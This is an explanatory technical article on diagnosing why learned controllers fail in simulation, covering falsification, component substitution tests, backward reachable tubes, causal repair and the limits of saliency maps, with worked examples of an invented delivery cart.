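# Explaining Why a Learned Controller Failed

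## What does falsification find, and what would explain it?

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained system that turns observations into actions. It usually contains a neural network, and sometimes consists only of one. Learned controllers steer cars from camera images, guide aircraft along runways and move robot arms. Engineers train them on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error, but neither method guarantees that a controller will behave well in scenes that were not part of its training. So engineers also test them, usually in a simulator, and leave much of the testing to a program that changes the simulated scene until the controller fails. This automated search is called falsification.

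Falsification finds a scene in which the controller crashes, but it doesn't show why. An explanation must identify which features of the scene caused the failure and what flaw in the controller allowed them to cause it. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing safety-critical systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification and explainability as separate subjects, with falsification first.

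### The loop and the specification

A camera-driven controller works in a loop. At each time step $t$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
I_t &= S(x_t, d) \\
u_t &= \pi(I_t) \\
x_{t+1} &= f(x_t, u_t, d)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the vehicle (its position, heading and speed) and $d$ is the scene, which is everything outside the vehicle, such as the time of day and the position of obstacles. The camera $S$ turns the state and scene into an image $I_t$, and the policy $\pi$ turns the image into an action $u_t$, for instance a steering angle. The physics $f$ then determines the vehicle's next state, which also depends on the scene because, for example, a wet road changes how a car turns. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) describes camera-driven controllers in nearly this form, but in continuous time.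 The policy may be a single network, or a network that estimates the vehicle's position followed by a simple formula that computes the steering angle.

The loop is closed: each action changes the next image. One complete run from a starting state is a rollout.

To count a rollout as a failure, the tester needs a specification, a precise condition that the run must satisfy. Take an invented delivery cart that must stay within 2 m of a painted line. If $y_t$ is its sideways distance from the line in metres, the condition is $|y_t| \le 2$ at every step, and a natural score for the run is

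$$\rho = \min_t \,(2 - |y_t|).$$

This score is the robustness value. A run that strays at most 0.6 m scores 1.4, one that strays 1.7 m scores 0.3, and one that strays 2.3 m scores −0.3, which is a violation. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues give the general idea in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*. If a run satisfies its specification, its robustness value is the radius of the widest tube around its trajectory in which every other trajectory also satisfies the specification. For the cart's second run, the tube extends 0.3 m on each side.

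The search uses the robustness value to choose which scene to simulate next. Suppose the program can change two scene parameters, the hour of the day and the position of a parked bicycle. It simulates a run at noon and gets a value of 1.4. It moves the clock to 16:00 and gets 0.3. Because the value fell, it then tries 17:00, gets −0.3 and stops. Real falsifiers use more sophisticated methods to choose the next scene. Some choose it using a statistical model of how the robustness value depends on the scene parameters, while others mutate and recombine scenes they have already tested.

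Specifications for real machines have more parts. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) set five conditions for a small aircraft's final approach. Its forward speed must stay near 1.3 times its stall speed, and its sideways speed below 1.51 m/s. It must not climb, nor descend at more than twice the standard rate. It must stay within 2° of the runway's centre line on either side, and within 0.7° of a 3° glide path. They simulated landings from a 21 by 21 grid of starting positions, up to 10 m off the glide path sideways and in height. When the controller received exact positions from the simulator, it tolerated starts from 6 m on one side to 7 m on the other, and from 9 m below the path to 8 m above. When most of the position data came from the camera, it tolerated starts only from 4 m on one side to 6 m on the other, and from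 7 m below to 6 m above.

In that experiment, starting far to the side tended to break the condition on sideways speed, and starting far above or below tended to break the one on descent. The camera clearly reduces the safety margin somewhat. But the results do not show whether the failures come mostly from perception, from the controller or from both, which is the question the paper closes with.

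### What kind of evidence a found failure is

A failure found by directed search is a poor guide to how often the controller fails or what usually makes it fail. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification is the first task, and unlike the other two, it doesn't require a model of how often each disturbance occurs in the world. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the field in the same way.

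A falsifier is designed to find a violation with as little simulation as possible. If it works outward from scenes that already came close to failing, the failures it finds tend to cluster in whichever region it reached first. They also share whatever the search held fixed. The falsifier that Elimelech and colleagues built for a simulated car adds and removes obstacles but never alters the track, so all the crashes from one starting scene share the same bends. An engineer could not conclude from fifty such crashes that the bends matter. The same caution applies to any explanation based on what a set of found failures has in common.

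The form of the failing input also limits the explanation. Often the input is a list of scene parameters, such as "17:00, bicycle at 3 m", so the explanation can be a threshold rule. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a method that extracts such rules from a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a series of threshold tests. The method collects the tests on the path from a leaf containing a failure back to the root. In one worked example, the tests require an input called phi to be at most 4.18 and also at most 7.525, which reduces to the first condition. These rules are easy to check, but they can only include parameters that someone chose to list. If a shadow causes the failure and the list contains only the hour, the rule will be a time, such as "after 16:30".

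A single image contains the shadow, and an engineer can cover or repaint parts of that image and record how the policy's action changes. The engineer cannot continue the run from the image alone, so this shows which changes alter the next action but not whether the cart would still have left the path.

A whole image sequence shows the order of events but is awkward to edit. If someone changes frame 40, the policy may steer differently, and the recorded frame 41 would then no longer match what the camera would see. Elimelech and colleagues therefore treat the scene as the input to a test and the camera stream as one of its outputs. Anyone with the scene and the simulator can change one thing and rerun everything that follows from it.

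### Trigger and fault

Suppose that at 17:00 a lamppost throws a long shadow across the cart's path, and that the cart stays near the line once an engineer deletes the shadow from the simulation. The shadow is then the trigger, the feature of the failing input whose change alters the outcome. The fault is the defect in the system that makes the trigger harmful, and at least three different faults fit the story:

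- The training images all date from around midday. The network has never met a long shadow, and its output there is more or less arbitrary.
- The training images include shadows, but the painted line was always the sharpest edge in view, and the network learned to follow the sharpest edge. At 17:00 that edge is the shadow's.
- The network's estimate of the cart's position jumps by 20 cm as the shadow passes, which ought to be harmless. The steering formula overreacts, and each correction swings the cart wider than the last.

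These faults need different repairs. More evening images should fix the first. They might not fix the second, because a garden hose or a wet tyre track can also be the sharpest edge in view. The third needs a gentler steering formula and perhaps no retraining. Deleting the shadow prevents the failure in every case, so an engineer who has done only that knows what triggered the failure but not what to fix.

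### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Even for the trigger alone, the right answer depends on what someone wants to do with it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, separate two aims: to reproduce a failure and to avoid it. Their example is a simulated car, steered by a neural network, that crashes into obstacle 6 on a track with several numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash with everything else gone. One might expect that taking away obstacle 3 would then prevent it. It does not, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 also suffice. Taking away 1 and 3 together does prevent the crash, although those two on an otherwise empty track would not cause it. (Taking away obstacle 6 works too, but trivially, since that is the one the car hits.)

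A developer who wants more examples of a rare failure can therefore keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary the rest, while moving obstacles 1 and 3 would prevent the crash in this run. Yaacov and colleagues describe avoidance as repair, which is accurate for a person who can clear the track. It isn't accurate for the developer, because moving obstacles leaves the network unchanged and the fault still in it.

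### Why a controller is harder to explain than a classifier

Some of the methods now used on controllers were first used on image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. Each label is right or wrong on its own. A ten-second controller run at 20 frames a second contains 200 images and 200 actions, and success or failure is judged for the run as a whole.

Small errors can add up over those frames. If the cart drifts 1 cm sideways per frame and the policy does not correct it, the cart is 2 m from the line after 200 frames, though no single action looked bad. The last frame before the violation may therefore be the least informative. The loop can also cancel errors, because the next image shows the cart off course and a working policy steers back. Chakraborty and colleagues found both effects in a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. A large error in the estimated position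 did no harm from some starting positions, while a small one from others ended with the aircraft off the runway. So an explanation of why the network misjudged one image can be correct but irrelevant to the failure.

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, point out that a classifier receives its whole image at once, but a car that crashes early never sees the obstacles at the far end of the track, so those obstacles cannot belong to the explanation. They also show a case in which removing an obstacle leads the car to crash somewhere else. A pass-or-fail verdict would count that as the same failure. Comparing exact trajectories would instead treat even slightly different paths as different failures, and the slightest change to the scene alters the path. Their remedy is to let the user define types of failure, for example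 by which obstacle the car hits, and to explain only the type that occurred. Every explanation therefore depends on how the user defined those types beforehand.

With failure types fixed in this way, Elimelech and colleagues examined 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles. The smallest set of obstacles that reproduced a crash had a median size of 2 on the emptiest tracks and 3 on the most crowded. Most of the obstacles were therefore irrelevant, but a single one was typically not enough to reproduce the crash.

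### Four ways of looking for the explanation

Researchers have developed four kinds of method for this problem. A saliency map is a heat map of how much each region of an image influences the controller's output. A counterfactual image is an edited or generated version of the failing image on which the controller behaves differently, so comparing the two suggests what triggered the failure. In a semantic perturbation, the engineer changes only one meaningful feature of the scene, such as the time of day or the shadows, and runs the controller again. Concept methods link activity inside the network to properties that people can name. For example, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a failed episode in which a robot policy's internal signal for closing the gripper came on before its signal for having the bowl within reach.

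## Which component failed, and at what moment?

Saliency maps and counterfactual images explain one output for one image. A heat map of frame 190 won't explain a crash caused by the network's error at frame 40. If the steering formula overcorrected for a small error, studying pixels won't reveal the fault, because the formula doesn't take pixels as input. An engineer can find which component failed, and at which frame, by rerunning the simulation before examining any image in detail.

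### Replacing one component at a time

Suppose the controller is a position-estimating network followed by a steering formula. The substitution test then has four steps:

1. Rerun the failing scene unchanged, to confirm that the failure recurs.
2. Replace the network's estimate with the true position, which the simulator knows, and run again from the same start. If the failure disappears, it depended on an error in perception.
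3. Restore the network and replace the steering formula with a trusted one. If the failure disappears, it depended on the formula.
4. Replace both. If the vehicle still fails, the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in a starting state that no controller could recover from.

The invented delivery cart, which must stay within 2 m of its line, shows how to read the results. Let $y_t$ be its sideways position in metres and $\hat y_t$ the network's estimate, and let the formula move the cart by

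$$y_{t+1} = y_t - k\,\hat y_t .$$

If the estimate is accurate, a correction with $k = 1$ returns the cart to the line in one step. With $k$ above 2, each correction moves the cart across the line and leaves it farther away than before. The trusted formula uses $k = 0.5$.

Suppose $k = 2.2$, the cart starts on the line, and a shadow makes the estimate 0.2 m too high in the first frame only. The cart moves to −0.44 m, then 0.53 m, then −0.63 m, and by step 10 it is 2.27 m from the line. With the true position it never leaves the line, and with the trusted formula it strays only 0.1 m. The top row of the table gives the robustness values, with each run ending at its first violation. The other rows are for carts with different faults.

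| Cart | Original | True position | Trusted formula | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreacting formula: $k = 2.2$, one error of 0.2 m | −0.27 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Large errors: $k = 1.5$, errors of +1 m, then −1 m | −0.25 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Two faults: $k = 2.2$, constant error of 3 m, start 1 m off the line | −5.80 | −0.07 | −0.50 | 1.0 |

The cart with two faults needs both repairs, since replacing either component alone doesn't prevent the failure. For the other carts either replacement is enough, so you can't tell from passing and failing runs which component to repair. In the cart with large errors, both components contribute, because the estimate jumps by metres and the formula amplifies the jumps. In the cart with the overreacting formula, perception contributes only slightly, if at all. Another run confirms this, since that cart still breaks its limit at step 13 when it has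 perfect perception and starts 0.2 m off the line.

The engineer therefore needs a requirement for each component, such as how large an error the formula must tolerate, in order to assign blame. Shoouri and colleagues measured something close to this for their landing system. They gave the controller true values from the simulator, added noise to one variable at a time, and increased it until a falsification tool found a violation. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m in sideways position and 2.5° in heading. The camera system's average errors were 0.28 m and 0.04°, and landings that began on the glide path met the specification. These tolerances are rough, because the tool tried only five noise samples for each bound and kept every other variable exact.

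They propose, as future work, a monitor that compares the vision estimates with the true positions during each run, so that every failure comes with a record of the perception error. The order of events in that record would matter, because when their vision system failed, the aircraft had usually already begun to oscillate so severely that the runway left the image. In such runs the largest perception error comes late, and the failure may have started in the controller.

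### Results on driving and navigation software

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the test to Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. They searched a simulator for collisions in which only one module had erred during the last half second. They then reran each collision, correcting that module's output from its first error in that window onward. The correction prevented 89.2% of the collisions blamed on perception, 89.3% of those blamed on prediction, and all of those blamed on planning or control.

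We can learn little from the two perfect scores. A plan or a steering command has no single correct value, so Wang and colleagues substituted immediate braking, which prevents many collisions whatever caused them. The half-second window also leaves out any earlier mistake that put the car in a dangerous position.

In preliminary experiments by Wang and colleagues, two existing falsifiers produced 363 collisions, of which 237 could not be traced to just one module, typically because several had erred. Errors in one module often did no harm. When the researchers distorted the detected outlines of objects by up to 20% in runs that had gone well, only 6% of the runs failed. At 50% distortion, 19% failed. So an engineer who finds a perception error in a failing run still has to show, by substitution, that it mattered.

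Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* for agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. They divided each agent into perception, memory, planning and decision. Correcting the output they blamed fixed 81.30% to 96.69% of failures. However, the perception output they treated as correct came from another image-labelling model, which can itself be wrong.

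Simulator truth can be too good, because it includes objects that a camera could not see. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system whose planner reads the scene directly from the simulator, so its input includes a pedestrian behind a parked truck. If an engineer substitutes that input for a camera's output, a crash may disappear even though no camera could have prevented it. A fairer substitute contains only the objects in the camera's view.

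The size of the improvement from substituting true information also doesn't show which component is weakest. In *SCOPER* (2026), a study of robot agents, providing true object states raised success by 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points, while providing true feedback on whether the last action had worked raised it by 6.8 to 12.4. The study warns against concluding that checking actions is the weaker ability, because the two kinds of feedback carry different information. Outside a simulator, the true information may not be available. *SETA* (2026) instead checks whether each module's output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way, and estimates statistically which module's errors lead to system failures.

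### Finding the decisive moment

To find the moment, the engineer saves the state at every step and replaces the component only from step $n$ onwards. The latest $n$ that still prevents the failure is the last chance to repair the run, and it depends on which component is replaced. For the cart with the overreacting formula, switching to the trusted formula prevents the failure as late as step 9, when the cart is 1.89 m out. Supplying the true position prevents it only from step 0, because every later estimate was correct.

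Similar definitions exist for single actions. *CausalFlow* (2026), which concerns software agents, counts a step as responsible if replacing it in at least one way and rerunning everything after it turns failure into success. *ReplayRCA* (2026), also about software agents, repeats the rerun several times and reports the fraction that succeed. A successful replacement doesn't prove that the original action was a mistake, since a skilful move at step 30 may make up for an error at step 10. *Apprentice* (2026) measures how critical a moment in a video game is by how many consecutive wrong actions an expert can still recover from. *FAR* (2026) uses a less direct method that takes less computation, looking for a sharp drop in a learned estimate of how well the run will turn out.

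Testing every action separately takes a lot of computation when a policy makes thousands of decisions. In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2021), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues adapted a software debugging method that ranks the lines of a program by how often they run in failing tests compared with passing ones. They rank states instead of lines. They choose a default action, usually "repeat the previous action", and run the policy many times. The first time a run reaches a state, they replace the policy's action with the default with a fixed probability, and they keep that choice if the state comes up again. They then mark the run as passed or failed, for example by whether its reward exceeded a threshold.

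For each state, the method counts how many runs passed and failed when the policy acted there, and how many passed and failed when the default did. Suppose that at a certain bend, 45 of 50 runs fail with the default, but only 10 of 50 fail with the policy's own action. The decision at that bend clearly matters. If 25 of 50 fail either way, it probably doesn't. Four standard debugging formulas turn these counts into a ranking. Each run changes many decisions at once, so the same set of runs can be used for every state, but the ranking then rests on correlations across runs rather than a separate test of each decision.

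Computing an exact ranking for comparison takes too much computation, so Pouget and colleagues built "pruned" policies, which use the original policy in the top-ranked states and the default everywhere else. In CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, the pruned policy recovered 90% of the original reward when the original policy was restored in 31% of the states, where it chose 22% of all actions. With a random ranking, reaching the same reward took 65% of the states and 69% of the actions. The highest-ranked decisions came in the rare moments when the pole was close to falling.

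The results were weaker on Atari games. In 6 of 23 games, no pruned policy recovered 90% of the reward, and in 13 of the other 17, reaching that level required the original policy to choose at least 84% of the actions. The states came from screen images shrunk to 18 by 14 grey pixels, which may be too crude for some games.

A high rank means that a bad decision in that state would do a lot of harm, but the policy may have decided well there. When Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one, the two agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states, so most of the difference between them lay further down the ranking.

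### Backward reachable tubes

When the vehicle's physics is known, an engineer can compute which states lead to failure. A backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which the system reaches an unsafe state within a given time. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, computed such tubes for two camera-driven controllers. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the unsafe region, negative inside it. The value of a state is the smallest distance that a run from it ever reaches:

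$$V(x) = \min_{\tau}\, l\big(x(\tau)\big).$$

The tube contains every state with $V(x) \le 0$. The function $V$ in effect gives a robustness value for every starting state, not just one.

To compute it, Chakraborty and Bansal lay a grid over the states, render the camera image at each grid point, and record the controller's action. They then solve an equation backwards in time. In discrete steps it amounts to

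$$V_t(x) = \min\{\,l(x),\; V_{t+1}(x')\,\},$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ under the recorded action. Each image needs rendering only once, however many runs pass through that state. The result is approximate, because $x'$ usually falls between grid points.

The tube shows why the same perception error can be harmless in one state and fatal in another. For the cart with $k = 0.5$, an estimate 3 m too low moves it from the line to 1.5 m, which is safe, but from 1.8 m to 2.4 m, which is fatal. Chakraborty and Bansal give the example of a fast drone, for which a wrong prediction is far more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway.

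In a deterministic simulation, every state of a failing run, including the first, lies inside the tube of the controller as built, so that tube can't be used to choose which frames to examine. The tube for the same controller with perfect perception can be used if the failing run starts outside it. The run must then enter that tube at some point, and from then on even perfect estimates would not prevent the failure. The frames worth examining are those before that entry, particularly those with large estimation errors.

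Chakraborty and Bansal computed both tubes for an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and fails if it strays 10 m from the runway's centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a formula uses those estimates to steer. The tube was smaller with perfect perception, especially near the runway's edges. When the aircraft is near an edge and points away from the centre line, the image shows little of the runway and the network's estimates are poor. With the network, the tube was also larger on the right, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from that side.

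Their other system is a wheeled robot that crosses offices and hallways. A network picks the next waypoint from the camera image, and a planner computes a smooth path to it. They computed the states from which the robot reaches its goal without a collision, then examined the rest. Near furniture, the planned path bent around the obstacle but not far enough, and the robot hit a table corner or the legs of a chair. When it started further from the chairs, with a clearer view, it reached the goal. It also steered into gaps too narrow for its body, and in one hallway the network placed waypoints inside a wall. These failures need different remedies. For the gaps, Chakraborty and Bansal suggest adding a depth estimate or training more near narrow passages.

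The taxiing analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The robot analysis took 6.5 days because the robot's five state variables produced about 24 million grid points, and each additional variable would multiply that number. People still had to look through the failures and work out what they had in common.

### Searching for a repair

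A tube shows where a controller fails, but not which of its responses would have to change. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-step diagnosis to look for those responses without examining the network's internals.

The first step is to build a causal model of the component's behaviour. This involves dividing its possible inputs and outputs into cells, recording which output cell each input cell leads to, and making the cells smaller until this coarse table reproduces the original failure. Each entry in the table is then a variable that can be changed, and the simulator shows whether the run succeeds after the change.

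The second step searches for a cause by trying random tables until one makes the run succeed. It then undoes that table's changes one by one, keeping each reversal only if the run still succeeds. The changes that remain mark the responses that caused the failure, and the resulting table is the repair.

The test case was a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, which must first roll back up the opposite slope. A small neural network drove it and missed the deadline of 110 time steps. The table had 252 input cells, each for a combination of position and speed, and the repair changed 153 of them. This cause can't be minimal, although the method is meant to return a minimal one. A run of fewer than 110 steps passes through at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the changes had no effect on the repaired run.

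If the search finds a repair, the repaired system is guaranteed to satisfy the specification from the one starting state under study, provided that the simulator is exact and deterministic. It may fail from other starting states. If the search finds nothing, the guarantee concerns only the share of tables that would work. After 3,838 random tables fail in a row, Lu and colleagues can state with 95% confidence that at most one in a thousand would prevent the failure. They take this as a sign that the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in another component. That inference is weak, as they partly acknowledge. With 252 input cells and 20 output cells, there are about $10^{328}$ possible tables, so up to about $10^{325}$ of them could still be repairs.

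The method divides a component's input space into cells, which is feasible for components with a few numerical inputs, such as a steering formula, but not for components that take camera images.

### Policies with no separate perception output

Many newer policies are end-to-end, meaning that one network takes the image and produces the action, with no position estimate in between. An engineer can still find the decisive moment by replacing the action at any step or by computing a tube, since both need only the policy's actions. But there is no estimate to replace with the true position, so the engineer can't use that test to tell whether a wrong action came from misjudging the scene or from responding badly to a scene judged correctly.

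Some models also produce language, which gives indirect evidence of which component failed. *VLAN* (2026), a study of navigation models, records whether each model names the obstacle correctly and whether its planned movement succeeds. The two models with the lowest success rates both named the obstacle wrongly and failed the movement in 63.4% and 61.4% of cases. The study cautions that a correct name followed by a failed movement doesn't establish that the fault lies in action generation. A model may also name an obstacle correctly without using that knowledge to choose its movement. Researchers have to read the network's internal activity to find out what it registered about the scene when it acted.

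## Can a saliency map show what caused the failure?

Once an engineer knows in which frame a policy went wrong, the next step is to find what in that frame led to the wrong action. A saliency map scores each region of the frame by its influence on the policy's output. It doesn't require a separate position estimate, so it also works for end-to-end policies.

### How to compute the scores

Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$, and let $F(x)$ be the output that the engineer wants to explain, such as the steering angle. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter:

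$$G_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

A gradient saliency map takes only one backward pass through the network to compute. But it measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, so it is zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if deleting the pixel would change the output a lot.

Integrated gradients is a method that deals with this levelling off. It starts from a baseline image $b$, usually all black, and brightens it gradually until it becomes the real image. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

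$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, a property called completeness.

Perturbation methods need no gradients. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small patch of a video game frame at a time and run the network again. If $I$ is the frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a soft round mask centred on the patch, the altered frame and the patch's score are

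$$
\begin{aligned}
I' &= (1-M)\odot I + M\odot A \\
S &= \tfrac12\,\lVert F(I)-F(I')\rVert^2
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies images pixel by pixel. To explain the policy's choice of action, they take $F$ to be the list of raw scores that the network gives to the possible actions. Other researchers cover the patch with a grey square instead. The square adds edges and a colour of its own, and the network may respond to those.

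Many newer networks contain attention layers, which provide a map at no extra cost. Such a layer computes two vectors for each region, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the keys with a query vector $q$ and mixes the values accordingly:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i ,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The attention weight $a_i$ shows how much of a region's vector goes into the mix. It doesn't show whether later layers make any use of that vector, so a region with a large weight may have little effect on the action.

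### A four-region example

Suppose the delivery cart's camera image has just four regions, which show the painted line, a shadow, a bicycle and the sky. Their contrasts, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The policy moves the cart sideways by

$$u = \min(1,\,2x_{\text{shadow}}) - x_{\text{line}}$$

metres, with positive values to the right. The shadow pulls the cart right by up to 1 m and the line pulls it left, so here the cart moves 0.5 m to the right. The table shows the score of each region under different methods. The last two rows use the squared score of Greydanus and colleagues.

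| Method | Line | Shadow | Bicycle | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur that halves the contrast | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Blanking the region | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient misses the shadow because the shadow's effect on the cart stops growing once its contrast reaches 0.5. Blurring ranks the line above the shadow because a shadow with half the contrast still pulls the cart 0.8 m. Blanking the region and integrated gradients both rank the shadow first. All the calculations are correct, but they measure different properties of the same policy.

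The map also depends on which output the engineer explains. Suppose the network also produces a value estimate of $1 - x_{\text{bicycle}}$, which predicts how well the rest of the run will go. The engineer could explain that estimate, or could explain the robustness value after the next move, which for this cart is 2 m minus its distance from the line. The next table shows each output with the region present minus its value with the region blanked.

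| Output | Line | Shadow | Bicycle | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value estimate | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Robustness value, cart 1.6 m right of the line | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness value, cart 1.6 m left of the line | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

When the cart starts 1.6 m to the right, the shadow's pull takes it to 2.1 m and causes the failure. When it starts 1.6 m to the left, the same pull keeps it within the limit. The steering map is identical in both cases, so it can't show whether the shadow's influence was harmful or helpful. The value map highlights only the bicycle, which had no effect on the steering.

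The robustness value is therefore the best output for explaining a failure, but it takes the most computation. It depends on later frames over a longer run, so the engineer has to rerun the simulation for every region. Most published maps instead show what affects the action or the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues computed both kinds of map for policies that play Atari games and found that they usually highlighted very different regions. In Space Invaders, the action map highlighted an alien when the policy began to aim at it, and the value map highlighted the alien shortly before the shot landed.

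They also used the maps to debug policies that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that several partly trained policies responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts, and kept running into them. So the researchers checked the reward and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. This was a plausible cause, but they did not confirm it by adding a penalty and retraining the policy.

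A low score is harder to interpret because their method blurs only the current frame, while their policies also have a memory of earlier ones. In Pong, the map highlighted the policy's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the policy had learned a fixed series of moves against a predictable opponent. But a policy that used its memory of the ball's path from earlier frames could produce the same map.

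### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map might look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in image classifiers in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map after each layer. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a lot in both tests.

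Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

With several layers randomised, people could still make out the photographed bird in the integrated gradients map, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original map. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by its brightness relative to the baseline, so the photograph remains visible whatever the network does.

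Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. This is a particular problem for driving and taxiing, because painted lines and shadows are strong edges. A saliency map could trace the shadow across the cart's path even if the network made no use of the shadow.

The weight test takes little enough compute to run on any failing frame. The engineer randomises the policy's last layers and recomputes the map. If the shadow is just as bright as before, the map is useless for debugging. Passing the test proves much less, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

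Failing a test isn't always conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images and the task. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Researchers still use the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses weight randomisation to check the maps of a new type of classifier.

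### Does a high score predict what a change would do?

An engineer who sees a bright region will usually infer that changing it would change the action. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for a large class of methods, this inference can be no better than a guess. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Both methods are complete, in the sense above. They are also linear, which means that if the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own term.

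Suppose the engineer uses a region's score to decide whether the output responds to moderate changes in that region. The sensitivity of this procedure is the probability that it detects a response when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no response when there is none. Both are for the worst-case network. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

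Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof relies on these methods depending on the network's behaviour all the way from the baseline to the image. For any behaviour near the image, one can construct a network that behaves that way there, then adjust its behaviour elsewhere to produce any score. In the cart's policy, integrated gradients gives the shadow a score of 1.0, even though the steering is the same at every contrast between 0.5 and 1. Conversely, if a policy's steering at a contrast of 0.8 happened to equal its steering with no shadow, the shadow's score would be 0, even if the cart swerved wildly at contrasts of 0.7 and 0.9.

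The theorem concerns the worst case among all networks that a flexible architecture can represent, so it doesn't prove that any given map is wrong. It also concerns only changes near the original image. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the region is blank is asking a different question, and for the cart, integrated gradients gives the exact answer. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient perfectly detects responses to small enough changes.

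To see whether the methods do as badly on trained networks as in the worst case, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests scored single pixels and changed each by at most 10% of its range, so they are weaker evidence about how the methods handle a whole shadow appearing or disappearing.

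They advise deciding exactly what question the map should answer, then querying the network directly. This can take many queries. In one example, the question is whether an output moves by more than 1% when ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, change by 5%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs of the network are enough to detect such a response over 90% of the time, with no false positives.

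Correlated features cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. For example, long shadows and orange light both come in the evening, so one cart policy might rely on the shadows and an equally accurate one on the light.

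### From bright regions to explanations of behaviour

Saliency methods score pixels, but an explanation of a failure describes how the policy responds to things such as shadows and ghosts. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied how researchers get from saliency maps to such explanations. In a set of 90 papers about policies trained by trial and error, they found 46 claims, from 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took bright regions to be what the policy was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental support.

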